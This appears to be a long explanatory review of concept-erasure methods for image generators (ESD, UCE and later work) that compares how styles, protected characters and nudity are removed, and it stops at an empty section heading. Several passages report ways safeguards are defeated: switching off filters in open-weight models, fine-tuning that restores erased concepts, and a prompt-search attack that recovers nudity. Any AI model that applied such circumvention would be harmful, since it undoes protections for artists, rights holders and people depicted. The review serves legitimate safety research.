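# Erasing artistic styles, protected characters and sexual content from image generators: one problem or several

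## How image generators learn concepts, and where one can be blocked

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers train its neural network on an enormous collection of captioned images, most of them copied from the web. *VisualErase* (2026) points out that checking everything in a collection that size remains difficult. As a result, the finished models can reproduce artists' styles, recognisable people and explicit scenes.

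Since 2023, a growing field of research has tried to remove such things. Researchers call this concept erasure, which means changing a trained generator, or how it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen concept, called the target concept. In practice, a concept can be anything a user can request in a prompt. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, applies the word to the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, freedom, violence and nudity.

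A living illustrator might want an image generator to stop imitating their style. A studio might want to keep its cartoon character, which copyright or trademark law protects, out of other people's generated pictures. A company that provides a generator to the public might want it to produce no sexual images, however users phrase their prompts.

Papers in the field tend to treat erasing styles, characters and sexual content as one problem. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) presented a single method for removing nudity, an artist's style or a class of objects, given only a short text description of what to remove. Whether these are one problem depends partly on how image generators work.

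### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. During training, the software takes an image, mixes in a random amount of noise (something like the static on an untuned television) and has a neural network estimate the noise. The experiments in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) favoured this target: having the network predict the clean image directly gave worse pictures. In symbols, training minimises

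$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

where $z_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, $c$ is the caption in numerical form, $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise that the network estimates. This usually takes between 25 and 1,000 steps, according to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Rough structure appears first and detail later, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. Much erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of generators that follows the Rombach team's design. This design saves computation by running the steps on a compressed version of the image and expanding it into pixels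 at the end. Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use flow matching, in which the network estimates a direction from noise towards an image. Lai and colleagues show that noise estimation and flow matching describe the same underlying process.

Training images of every kind adjust the same shared parameters, so the illustrator's style has no designated place in the model. A style, or the appearance of nudity, may come from what Gandikota and colleagues call "a large and unknown subset of the training data". Erasure methods therefore assume, as Xie and colleagues state openly, that concepts are at least partly separable inside the model, so that an editor can change one without disturbing the rest. Much of the technical dispute is about how well that assumption holds for a style, a cartoon character or nudity.

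### How the words get in

A second network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), one for each word or word fragment. Developers usually train the encoder separately and leave it fixed. In Stable Diffusion and other generators of its time, these vectors enter the image network at every denoising step through a mechanism called cross-attention.

Cross-attention is a kind of weighted lookup. Each location in the half-finished image produces a query vector, and each word produces a key vector and a value vector. The network compares the location's query with every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes the location the weighted average of the values:

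$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and $d$ is the length of a query or key.

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights for a picture of a bear and a bird, and the bear's pixels attended mostly to the word "bear". The layout settled in the early steps. When they held the weights from a picture of a lemon cake fixed and changed the kind of cake in the prompt, the new image kept the composition. So the weights largely determine where an object appears, while the values encode what it is. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) shows a similar split in Flux, where swapping the value vectors turns a cat into a dog and swapping the keys changes little.

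That makes cross-attention an obvious place to block a concept. Gandikota and colleagues describe its parameters as "a gateway to the prompt". But the same team compared two similar pictures of a car, made from different prompts, and found that the self-attention layers, through which parts of the image exchange information, contributed car features whether or not the word "car" was there. An edit to cross-attention can therefore miss an implicit prompt, which describes a concept without naming it. That may be tolerable if the illustrator's complaint is about people typing their name, but it is a serious problem for the provider who wants no sexual images.

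Blocking a concept earlier, in the text encoder, probably has a similar weakness. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, replaced each word's vector with an average taken over unrelated sentences, which kept the word's meaning and position but removed all information about the rest of the prompt. An automatic grader rated the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 and two versions of Flux about as good as before, so the image network does much of the combining of words itself. If an erasure only weakens one word in the encoder, the image network may still be able to produce the same concept from other words.

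Newer models connect text to images differently. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux process the two together in a transformer, and *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that erasure methods built for earlier designs transfer badly to them. "Single-stream" models such as Z-Image go further and run words and image through the same layers. According to *Z-Erase* (2026), applying existing fine-tuning methods directly to such a model made generation collapse, because suppressing the word also disturbed the image.

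### Five places to intervene

*AEGIS* (2026) sorts the technical options into four groups: filtering the training data, changing the model's parameters, guiding generation while it runs, and screening the output. Companies also screen prompts and set rules for users.

A concept can be blocked earliest by filtering the training data. A developer runs detectors over the collection, removes what they flag and trains on the rest. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, did this to remove explicit images for version 2.0. The effort required a full training run and took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor). Gandikota and colleagues ran the same 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0 and counted the images with exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 and version 2.0 produced 417, roughly half as many. Some users complained that the new version's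 pictures were worse.

Filtering the training data suits the provider, who knows before training what to exclude. It suits the illustrator badly, because their request will usually come after the model has been trained, and a company is unlikely to retrain it for one artist. For the studio, filtering may miss some images of a character. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman but may still leave in photographs of people wearing Spiderman costumes for Halloween.

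Most papers use "concept erasure" to mean changing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. ESD, a method from Gandikota's team, makes 1,000 small updates to a finished model and needs no new images. Other methods calculate new cross-attention weights directly. Many of these edits tie the target to a replacement concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives the example of making "Van Gogh" behave like "artist".

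Guidance leaves the weights alone and acts while the picture is forming. At each step a generator such as Stable Diffusion estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)], \quad \alpha > 1$$

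Replacing $c$ with the target concept and reversing the sign of the push moves the picture away from the target. Safe Latent Diffusion, a 2023 system, does this for unsafe content. Gandikota and colleagues tried the same technique on artists' names, to compare it with their own method.

Filters and usage rules work outside the model. A prompt filter refuses or rewrites a request, while an output filter runs a classifier over the finished image and withholds the image if the classifier flags it. Developers impose usage rules through licences and account suspensions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 came out in April 2022 and ran only on the company's servers. OpenAI filtered the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, screened the outputs, registered users and suspended suspicious ones. Researchers still got it to produce some NSFW ("not safe for work") images, which in this research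 means sexual, violent or disturbing ones. But Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale for non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

Bogen and colleagues divide all such measures into two kinds by their aim. Training-data removal aims to produce the model that would exist if certain examples had never been in its training data, and the surest way to do this is to retrain without them. Output suppression aims to make certain outputs less likely, or to block them, regardless of what the model has learned.

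### When anyone can download the weights

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Stable Diffusion 1.0 was released this way in August 2022, with a licence, a user agreement and an NSFW filter on its outputs. Kamachee and colleagues call the usage terms of such a model "effectively unenforceable", and users could easily switch off the filter. They can also remove prompt filters and guidance, because these are part of the code that runs the model, which the user controls. Only changes to the training data or the weights affect the downloaded model itself.

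Gandikota and colleagues went too far in 2023 when they claimed that for this reason nobody could circumvent their erasure, even with access to the weights. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then gave each edited model some ordinary further training that was not meant as an attack. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities from a model, they trained it on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of test images in which a classifier found the target before and after the extra training, for ESD and three other methods that edit the weights.

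| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Violence, hate, self-harm, harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 0% → 10% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 37% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 10% → 27% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 65% → 67% |

UCE looks like the robust method except in the last column, where it had failed to remove most of the unsafe images to begin with. The Iron Man figures are rough (the 27% is plus or minus 17 points), and the unsafe category does not include sexual images. Still, the same erasure method can hold up for one kind of concept and fail for another.

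Filtering the training data may last longer than safeguards added later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered language models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, more than ten times as many as with the best of those safeguards. Those models generate text, so the figure may not apply to image generators. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites such evidence but still describes safeguards for open-weight models as immature. Users can also teach a model new concepts. DreamBooth, a technique from September 2022, needs only three to five photographs to teach a generator a particular person's face.

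### How tests keep score

Nearly every test of erasure asks two things: how often the target still appears, and how often other concepts still appear correctly.

To check whether the target has been erased, testers write prompts that ask for it, generate a batch of images and measure the share in which it appears. Kim and Qi call this share the "erasure success rate", a misleading name because a lower number means better erasure. The result depends a good deal on the choice of prompts. The 4,703 prompts in the nudity comparison come from I2P, a standard collection of real users' prompts, many of which never mention anything explicit. Tests of style erasure mostly use prompts that name the artist.

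The second measure is needed because a model too damaged to produce usable images of anything would score perfectly on the first. One method in the study by Suriyakumar and colleagues did this much damage while removing unsafe content, and they left its result out. To catch such damage, testers repeat the count with prompts for concepts that should survive. They also use two general scores on everyday scenes: FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images, and the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. Neither score is likely to reveal whether erasing Van Gogh has also spoiled the styles of a few painters who resemble him. Testers therefore need separate prompts for neighbouring concepts, which are close to the target in meaning or appearance. Kim and Qi consider damage to non-target concepts under-studied.

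Automatic classifiers usually do the counting, with a different one for each kind of concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a celebrity detector for faces and a separate classifier for violent or hateful images. For Iron Man, they asked a vision-language model whether the character was in the picture and who was in it. Percentages from different columns of the same table are therefore hard to compare, since each depends on what its classifier misses. For artistic style, Gandikota and colleagues showed people five real works by an artist and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how closely another image resembled those works.

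## The view that one method can erase any concept

People who believe that one method can erase any concept think a provider only needs to name the unwanted thing for the software to remove it, and that the reason for removing it makes no technical difference. Two methods from 2023, ESD and UCE, established this approach, and their mathematics is the best argument for the view.

### ESD: training a model away from a description

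ESD comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* and starts from a wish about probabilities. Write $\theta^*$ for the original model's parameters and $\theta$ for the edited ones. Gandikota and colleagues want the edited model to produce an image $x$ less often the better a description $c$ fits it:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model produces the image, $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the description fits it, and $\eta$ (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, and "Van Gogh" fits the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.01. With $\eta = 1$, dividing each picture's original probability by the probability that "Van Gogh" fits it makes the second picture 90 times as likely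 as the first.

Nobody can easily compute these probabilities for a real generator, so the team rewrites the formula in terms of noise estimates, which the network does produce. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. The next step is to take the gradient, meaning the direction in which the image would have to change to become more likely. $P(c)$ drops out, because it does not depend on the image:

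$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)]$$

In a diffusion model, the noise estimate equals this gradient multiplied by a factor that depends only on the noise level (this follows from a result called Tweedie's formula). The factor is the same in every term, so noise estimates can take the place of the gradients:

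$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

The term without $c$ is the unconditional estimate, which the original model makes for an empty prompt. The edited model learns to output, for the target prompt, that estimate minus $\eta$ times the change that the prompt makes to the original model's estimate.

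Suppose that for one of the thousands of entries in a noise estimate, the original model's unconditional estimate is 0.2 and its estimate for "Van Gogh" is 0.5. With $\eta = 1$, the edited model should predict $0.2 - 1 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$. With $\eta = 3$, it should predict $-0.7$.

Ordinary guidance then magnifies the change. At a guidance strength of 7.5, which the ESD tests used, the original model's guided estimate is $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. If the edited model still predicts 0.2 for an empty prompt, its guided estimate is $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.3) = -2.05$, so the words "Van Gogh" now move the image away from his style as strongly as they used to move it closer.

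Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy partly denoises an image for the target prompt. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The software calculates the right-hand side of the formula from these two estimates and repeatedly adjusts the trainable copy so that its noise estimate moves towards the result. Because the model generates its own training images, nobody has to collect an illustrator's pictures to erase their style, or pornography to erase sexual content.

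The edit affects more than the exact words it targets. The team erased paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Paris's Iconic Monument", and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models still drew it in 38 on average, about half as often.

### UCE: one equation for a whole list

UCE stands for Unified Concept Editing. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispense with training and calculate the new weights directly. UCE replaces the two matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention, using the same calculation for both. With $W$ standing for either of them, it finds the matrix that minimises

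$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $W^{\text{old}}$ is the matrix in the original model, and $W$ is its replacement.
- $E$ is the list of concepts to edit, and $c_i$ is the text encoder's vector for one of them (its text embedding).
- $v_i^*$ is the key or value that the model should compute for that concept from now on. To replace an artist with "art", the editor sets $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_*$, where $c_*$ is the embedding of "art".
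- $P$ is the list of concepts to preserve, and $c_j$ is the embedding of one of them.
- $\lVert \cdot \rVert^2$ adds up the squares of a vector's entries, so each term measures how far the new output is from the wanted one.

This is a least-squares problem, the kind that also comes up in fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution. Take the derivative with respect to $W$, set it to zero, and collect the terms containing $W$ on one side:

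$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so $c_i c_i^{\top}$ is a square table. The $-1$ means the inverse of a matrix, which works like division. The inverse exists only if the embeddings in the two lists together cover every direction of the embedding space. The team ensures this by adding one extra preservation term for each dimension. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a later method that builds on UCE, keeps a term for the same purpose.

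In a toy example, each embedding has two numbers and the matrix is a single row, $W^{\text{old}} = (5, 3)$. "Van Gogh" is $(1, 0)$ and gives an output of 5. "Bicycle" is $(0, 1)$ and gives 3. The editor wants "Van Gogh" to give 2, the output for "art", and "bicycle" to stay at 3. The first bracket is $2 \times (1, 0) + 3 \times (0, 1) = (2, 3)$. The second is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so $W = (2, 3)$. "Van Gogh" now gives 2 and "bicycle" still gives 3. Real embeddings overlap, so the formula usually can't meet every target exactly. It minimizes the total error instead, and some of that error can fall on neighbouring concepts.

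### The same formula for a painter, a mouse and nudity

The target concept, written $c$ in ESD and $c_i$ in UCE, enters both formulas only as a text embedding. "Kelly McKernan" (a living painter), "Mickey Mouse" and "nudity" all become numbers in the same format, and each formula applies to them in the same way, with no term for who owns the concept or whom it could hurt.

The UCE paper emphasizes that the calculation stays the same for every job and only the wanted output changes. To erase a style, Gandikota and colleagues replace the artist's name with "art". For nudity, they use the output for an empty prompt. They also use the calculation to correct stereotypes, by adding small amounts of "male" or "female" to the embedding of a profession until the pictures are balanced.

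Someone still has to pick the replacement concept. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) leave this choice to the user in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, calling it "inherently subjective". A user erasing Barack Obama, for example, could replace him with a "person", an "African American" or a "U.S. president". Defenders of the one-method view can accept this, because the replacement is just another text input to the same formula.

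Researchers also still use these formulas, including on models newer than the ones they were written for. *AEGIS* still gives ESD's right-hand side as the usual training target. Fan and colleagues adapted ESD's objective to Flux and to video generators. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE can be applied to any architecture that computes its cross-attention keys and values with plain matrices. But when Chatthee and colleagues tried UCE on Flux, it failed to remove Mickey Mouse.

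### One pipeline and one audit

A company that runs a generator has to deal with several problems at once because, in the UCE paper's words, "all of these issues appear simultaneously in the same model". If each problem had its own tool, the company would have to apply the tools one after another, and each edit could disturb the one before. Gandikota and colleagues saw a similar effect with artists' styles, where ESD and another training-based method tended to damage the model more when they erased the artists in sequence.

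A joint edit erases all the concepts together instead of one after another, and it takes little compute. UCE takes less than a minute. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on a single graphics processor. Kim and Qi mention EMCID, which scales to more than 1,000 changes at once. Joint edits are appealing because retraining on filtered data takes far more compute.

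UCE can erase only so many concepts before it damages other images. Erasing 100 artists did little harm to everyday scenes, raising FID (lower is better) from 14.5 to 15.1. Erasing 500 raised it to 72.4, and the images no longer matched their prompts well. A provider erasing many concepts would need to keep track of the total number, whatever kinds they are.

A joint edit is also attractive in practice because it leaves only one model to audit, and the tester can check every entry on the list for erasure and for damage. The classifiers still differ by concept, though. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses NudeNet, a detector of body parts, for nudity; a general image classifier for objects; and a classifier trained on art for styles. Its nudity count includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a provider that copied this audit would also adopt a fairly strict definition of nudity.

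### The argument from provider policy

Technical papers seldom fully defend the moral side of this view, but the way they frame the problem implies a defence. Gandikota and colleagues ask "how a model creator can erase an undesired visual concept". They mention copyrighted content and pornography together as examples, without asking whether both are undesirable for the same reason.

The argument is that users of a provider's product have no general right to every picture it could make. The provider may therefore leave things out because the law requires it, because it fears a lawsuit, or because it finds them distasteful. It does not have to prove that each excluded thing is wrong, just as a stock-photo library does not have to justify the photographs it declines to carry. An illustrator's style, a studio's character and sexual images all go on one list, which the engineer uses as the specification.

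The ESD paper tests such a list. The team took the 20 terms that Safe Latent Diffusion, the guidance system from the previous section, steers away from by default, and erased them all as one long prompt. The terms include "child abuse", "suicide", "theft", "bodily fluids" and "obscene gestures", so the list mixes grave crimes with things that are merely unpleasant to look at. The table shows the share of images that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate, for three categories of test prompt.

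| Prompt category | Original model | "Nudity" erased | 20-term list erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 16% | 17% |
| Violence | 43% | 37% | 24% |
| Shocking | 52% | 41% | 16% |

Erasing the whole list suppressed sexual images about as well as erasing "nudity" alone, and it did much better on the other two. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives similar support, with a method that steers generation away from seven categories of unsafe content without changing any weights. Its average success rate was 73.1% with all seven at once and 73.6% with one at a time. SAFREE, an older guidance method, reached 41.9% on the seven.

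The policy argument is sound, but it shows only that a provider is permitted to remove an illustrator's style. If the provider would rather keep the style, the illustrator has no grounds in that argument to demand its removal. The same is true for a person whose face appears in sexual images. Both would probably say that the provider owes them the removal, but a policy list does not supply the reasons for such a duty. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether one tool can remove everything on the list.

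### The three-task test

Much of the evidence for the one-method view comes from a set of three tests that the ESD paper ran in 2023.

To test style erasure, Gandikota and colleagues chose four contemporary artists and the Japanese series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. People had reported that Stable Diffusion imitated all five. A small panel of thirteen participants rated images against each artist's real works, with 5 meaning they were most confident that the artist had made them. Genuine works averaged 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, slightly more than real works by similar artists (3.16). ESD lowered the imitations' score sharply, to 1.12, while Safe Latent Diffusion, applied to the artists' names, lowered it to 2.00.

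For nudity, the team used the I2P prompts, and ESD reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. For objects, they used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes that includes golf balls, parachutes and French horns. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2%. Erasure worked least well on churches, which the classifier still recognised in 54.2% of images. The edited model often left out the crosses but kept the building.

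Unlike the other two tasks, erasing objects such as French horns has little practical use in itself. The objects are stand-ins that a classifier can easily recognise. The UCE paper, which repeats the test, suggests that the same technique could remove harmful symbols.

Nudity, artistic styles and objects are still the standard test set in 2026. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) tests nudity, Van Gogh and Imagenette objects such as garbage trucks. *HOSE* (2026) uses Van Gogh, five object classes and unsafe prompts from I2P. *SACE* (2026) tests the same three tasks on visual autoregressive models, which predict a picture in successive parts instead of removing noise. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) keeps nudity and styles but replaces objects with celebrities, and runs the test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.

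The test doesn't regularly include cartoon characters, which is a weakness if the view is meant to cover the studio's complaint. Chatthee and colleagues do include an intellectual property category, made up of Mickey Mouse, R2D2, Grumpy Cat and the MacBook. They ran their method on this category, celebrities, styles and nudity, changing only the setting for erasure strength. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it balanced erasing and preserving better than the other methods they compared for the first three categories. On nudity it roughly matched DUO, which is known for doing well there. This is probably the most direct support for the view, because the team deliberately avoided tuning the method to each kind of concept.

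### Erasing different kinds at once

Most of these tests erase one concept at a time, each from a fresh copy of the model. A provider that wants to remove several concepts needs a single model with all of them erased.

The UCE paper made an early attempt, using a single edit to target artists' styles, nudity and gender stereotypes about 35 professions. The joint edit reduced nudity by 58%, compared with 49% for a UCE edit aimed at nudity alone. (ESD reached 64% in this comparison, although its own paper's figures amount to 83%.) The joint edit also balanced the professions by gender almost as well as a separate edit did. The paper gives no numbers for the styles after the joint edit, so the evidence that they stayed erased is weaker.

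In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) took on a harder task, erasing 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four terms for pornography from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. A language model first grouped the targets under broader headings, such as "bird" for jays and macaws and "person" for every celebrity. The pornography terms got an empty prompt. The team then trained one small set of add-on weights for each heading and merged the sets into the model by solving a least-squares problem with the same two parts as UCE's, one for the erased concepts and one for everything else.

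The table compares their method with UCE and MACE, another method for erasing many concepts. The first two columns show how often a classifier still recognised the erased targets. The last column shows how many times NudeNet detected explicit content in images generated from the I2P prompts.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Explicit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.9% | 7.8% | 163 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 158 |
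| Tu and colleagues | 7.5% | 4.2% | 121 |

Before the edit, the classifiers recognised about 87% of the celebrities and 97% of the objects that the team had selected. All three methods therefore removed most of the targeted celebrities and objects, but they also somewhat degraded those that should have stayed.

Tu and colleagues left artistic style out of this experiment because Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws few artists' styles reliably, apart from famous ones such as Van Gogh's and Monet's. This is awkward for the field because a method can easily seem to erase a style that the model could barely produce to begin with.

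*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) comes closer to the full combination. Its method, CeFlune, erased nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks and parachutes from one model by averaging the five training objectives at each step. The mean erasure score was 83.9%, compared with 96.2% when each concept was erased from a separate model. The score fell to 65.0% for nudity and 67.0% for churches, but stayed at 89.5% or above for the other three concepts.

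Joint erasure across kinds works, with some loss, but the detailed results do not clearly favour either view. Nudity was erased poorly, which fits the view that it is a special problem. But churches were erased about as poorly, while erasure worked better for two other objects and a painter's style. ESD also had trouble erasing churches in 2023, as did every older method in the *SACE* test. UCE did better in its own paper, where the classifier recognised a church in only 8.4% of images. A defender of the one-method view can fairly say that some concepts are harder to erase than others, and that the division between hard and easy does not match the division between styles, objects and sexual content.

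### ESD edits different layers for styles and for nudity

The original method, ESD, already differs by target in one respect. It has two versions with the same objective. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention parameters, and ESD-u changes only the others. Gandikota and colleagues use ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity and objects.

ESD-x edits cross-attention, which follows the words of the prompt, so it removes Van Gogh's style when someone types his name and mostly leaves other styles alone. ESD-u, when applied to Van Gogh, also stripped features of his style from pictures in the manner of other painters. The team wanted to remove nudity even when the prompt only implied it. On the sexual prompts, classifiers judged 35% of the original model's images inappropriate. At $\eta = 3$, ESD-x reduced this to 23% and ESD-u to 12%.

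Before running the formula, someone has to decide whether the concept should disappear from every picture or only when a user names it. Either choice could suit a cartoon character. The studio may object to prompts that describe its character without the name, which would favor ESD-u, the version the team used for objects. But the closest thing to a protected character in the ESD tests was the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, which the team grouped with the painters and erased with ESD-x, the version for concepts named in the prompt.

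Newer methods still treat some kinds of concept differently. *VisualErase* uses one training objective for Van Gogh, Taylor Swift and nudity, but it updates the attention layers for the first two and selected weights outside cross-attention for nudity. *Uni-AdaVD*, which has "universal" in its full title, also had to raise its strength setting from 5 to 8 to remove a pencil-sketch style from Flux, and from 1 to 1.5 to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, though some of that gap may come from the models.

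Chatthee and colleagues are the exception, since they edit only the cross-attention keys and values for all four of their categories. But their main nudity test uses prompts that name nudity, such as "naked man" and "nude woman". When they ran an attack that searches for other wordings, it recovered nudity in 83% of cases.

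## The view that each kind needs its own engineering

The choice between ESD-x and ESD-u, a minor exception in the one-method view, is the main point for people who think each kind of concept needs its own engineering. They argue that a painter's style, a cartoon character and a naked body form differently inside a generator, so an edit that suits one can be too weak or too destructive for another. If they are right, an engineer has to decide separately for each kind which layers to change, which denoising steps and parts of the picture to target, and what the model should draw instead.

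### Which layers control what

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from giving a generator two prompts at once. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) gave most of a model's cross-attention layers a prompt such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh" and gave a few adjacent layers a prompt for an ordinary painting. If the house came out without Van Gogh's style, those few layers controlled the style. The researchers repeated this with different groups of adjacent layers across the network and measured how well each picture still matched the original prompt. They identified the controlling layers by finding the group that produced the biggest drop in this match.

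The search was repeated for objects, including Snoopy (replaced with "a dog"), and for facts, such as who the British monarch is. In practice, these facts were about which person the model drew. The table gives the first layer in the controlling group.

| Model | Artistic style | Objects | Office-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
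| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

In SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, only three of the 70 cross-attention layers control style and only five control objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of images, made with and without the second prompt, and agreed in 92.6% of cases that the swap had changed the style, object or fact.

SDXL controls styles and objects from places 30 layers apart, which seems to support the view. But it controls office-holders from the same place as styles, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 controls styles and objects from the same place. In DeepFloyd, which has a different type of text encoder, the location depended on the prompt. It was layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president. An engineer who learned where one model controls styles would have to search again in the next.

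Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, carried out a similar search on newer generators, including Flux. They covered six categories, among them artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters and "safety" content such as nudity and gore. Instead of trying every position, they calculated how much each word adds to each part of the image in a given block (a group of layers):

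$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert$$

Here $a^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight of word $j$ at image location $i$, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the word's value vector, and $W^{h}_{o}$ converts the result into the form the image uses. The sum runs over the attention "heads", which are parallel copies of the lookup. A word can therefore have a large effect because its attention weight is high, its value vector is large, or both. The team averaged these contributions over the image and picked the blocks with the highest totals. They then gave those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" in place of "the Batman", to check that the concept disappeared.

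In Flux, copyrighted characters, celebrities and landmarks depended on relatively few blocks, while animals were spread across more. Styles varied considerably. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, four were enough to control about 80% of the artists' styles, but Picasso needed six to eight and Van Gogh about twelve. Style erasure is usually tested on Van Gogh, whose style may be spread across unusually many blocks, so a living illustrator's style might be easier to isolate.

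The locations are useful for erasure too. Zarei and colleagues erased 30 artists' styles from PixArt-α, one at a time, by training only five blocks. This removed the styles about as well as training the whole model, preserved other concepts better, and took 15–20% less training time. The result supports editing only the relevant blocks, although these differed between Picasso and Van Gogh as well as between styles and characters.

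### Which steps matter

When the model forms a concept may also matter. In *SDErasure*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Miao, Fang and colleagues reported that each concept depends on a small set of denoising steps. They say earlier methods make pictures of the erased concept look unnatural and pictures of unrelated things worse, and they blame much of this damage on "applying a uniform strategy to erase diverse concepts".

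Their method finds the critical steps with a diffusion classifier, which uses the generator itself to identify what an image contains. Such a classifier works because a network estimates the noise in a picture more accurately when it has a fitting caption. If adding the words "Van Gogh" improves the estimate a lot at only some steps, the style is taking shape at those steps. SDErasure then trains the model to steer away from the target at the selected steps, with or without a replacement concept, while other parts of the training objective protect image quality. Miao and colleagues report that FID fell from 9.51 to 6.74 while the target was still erased.

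This is the most explicit technical argument against treating every concept alike, but it concerns individual concepts rather than kinds of concept. If two painters' styles depend on different steps, using one method for all styles would repeat the mistake on a smaller scale.

The timing also depends on the type of generator. *SACE* examined Infinity, a model that builds a picture at a series of increasing resolutions. When the model was prompted for a nude, its attention to that word peaked at the first and coarsest resolution and never exceeded roughly a ten-thousandth of that level at later ones. *SACE* then used the same single point of intervention for nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches. An engineer working with Infinity's design therefore has little reason to choose a different moment for each kind.

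### Why a mask suits a character better than a style

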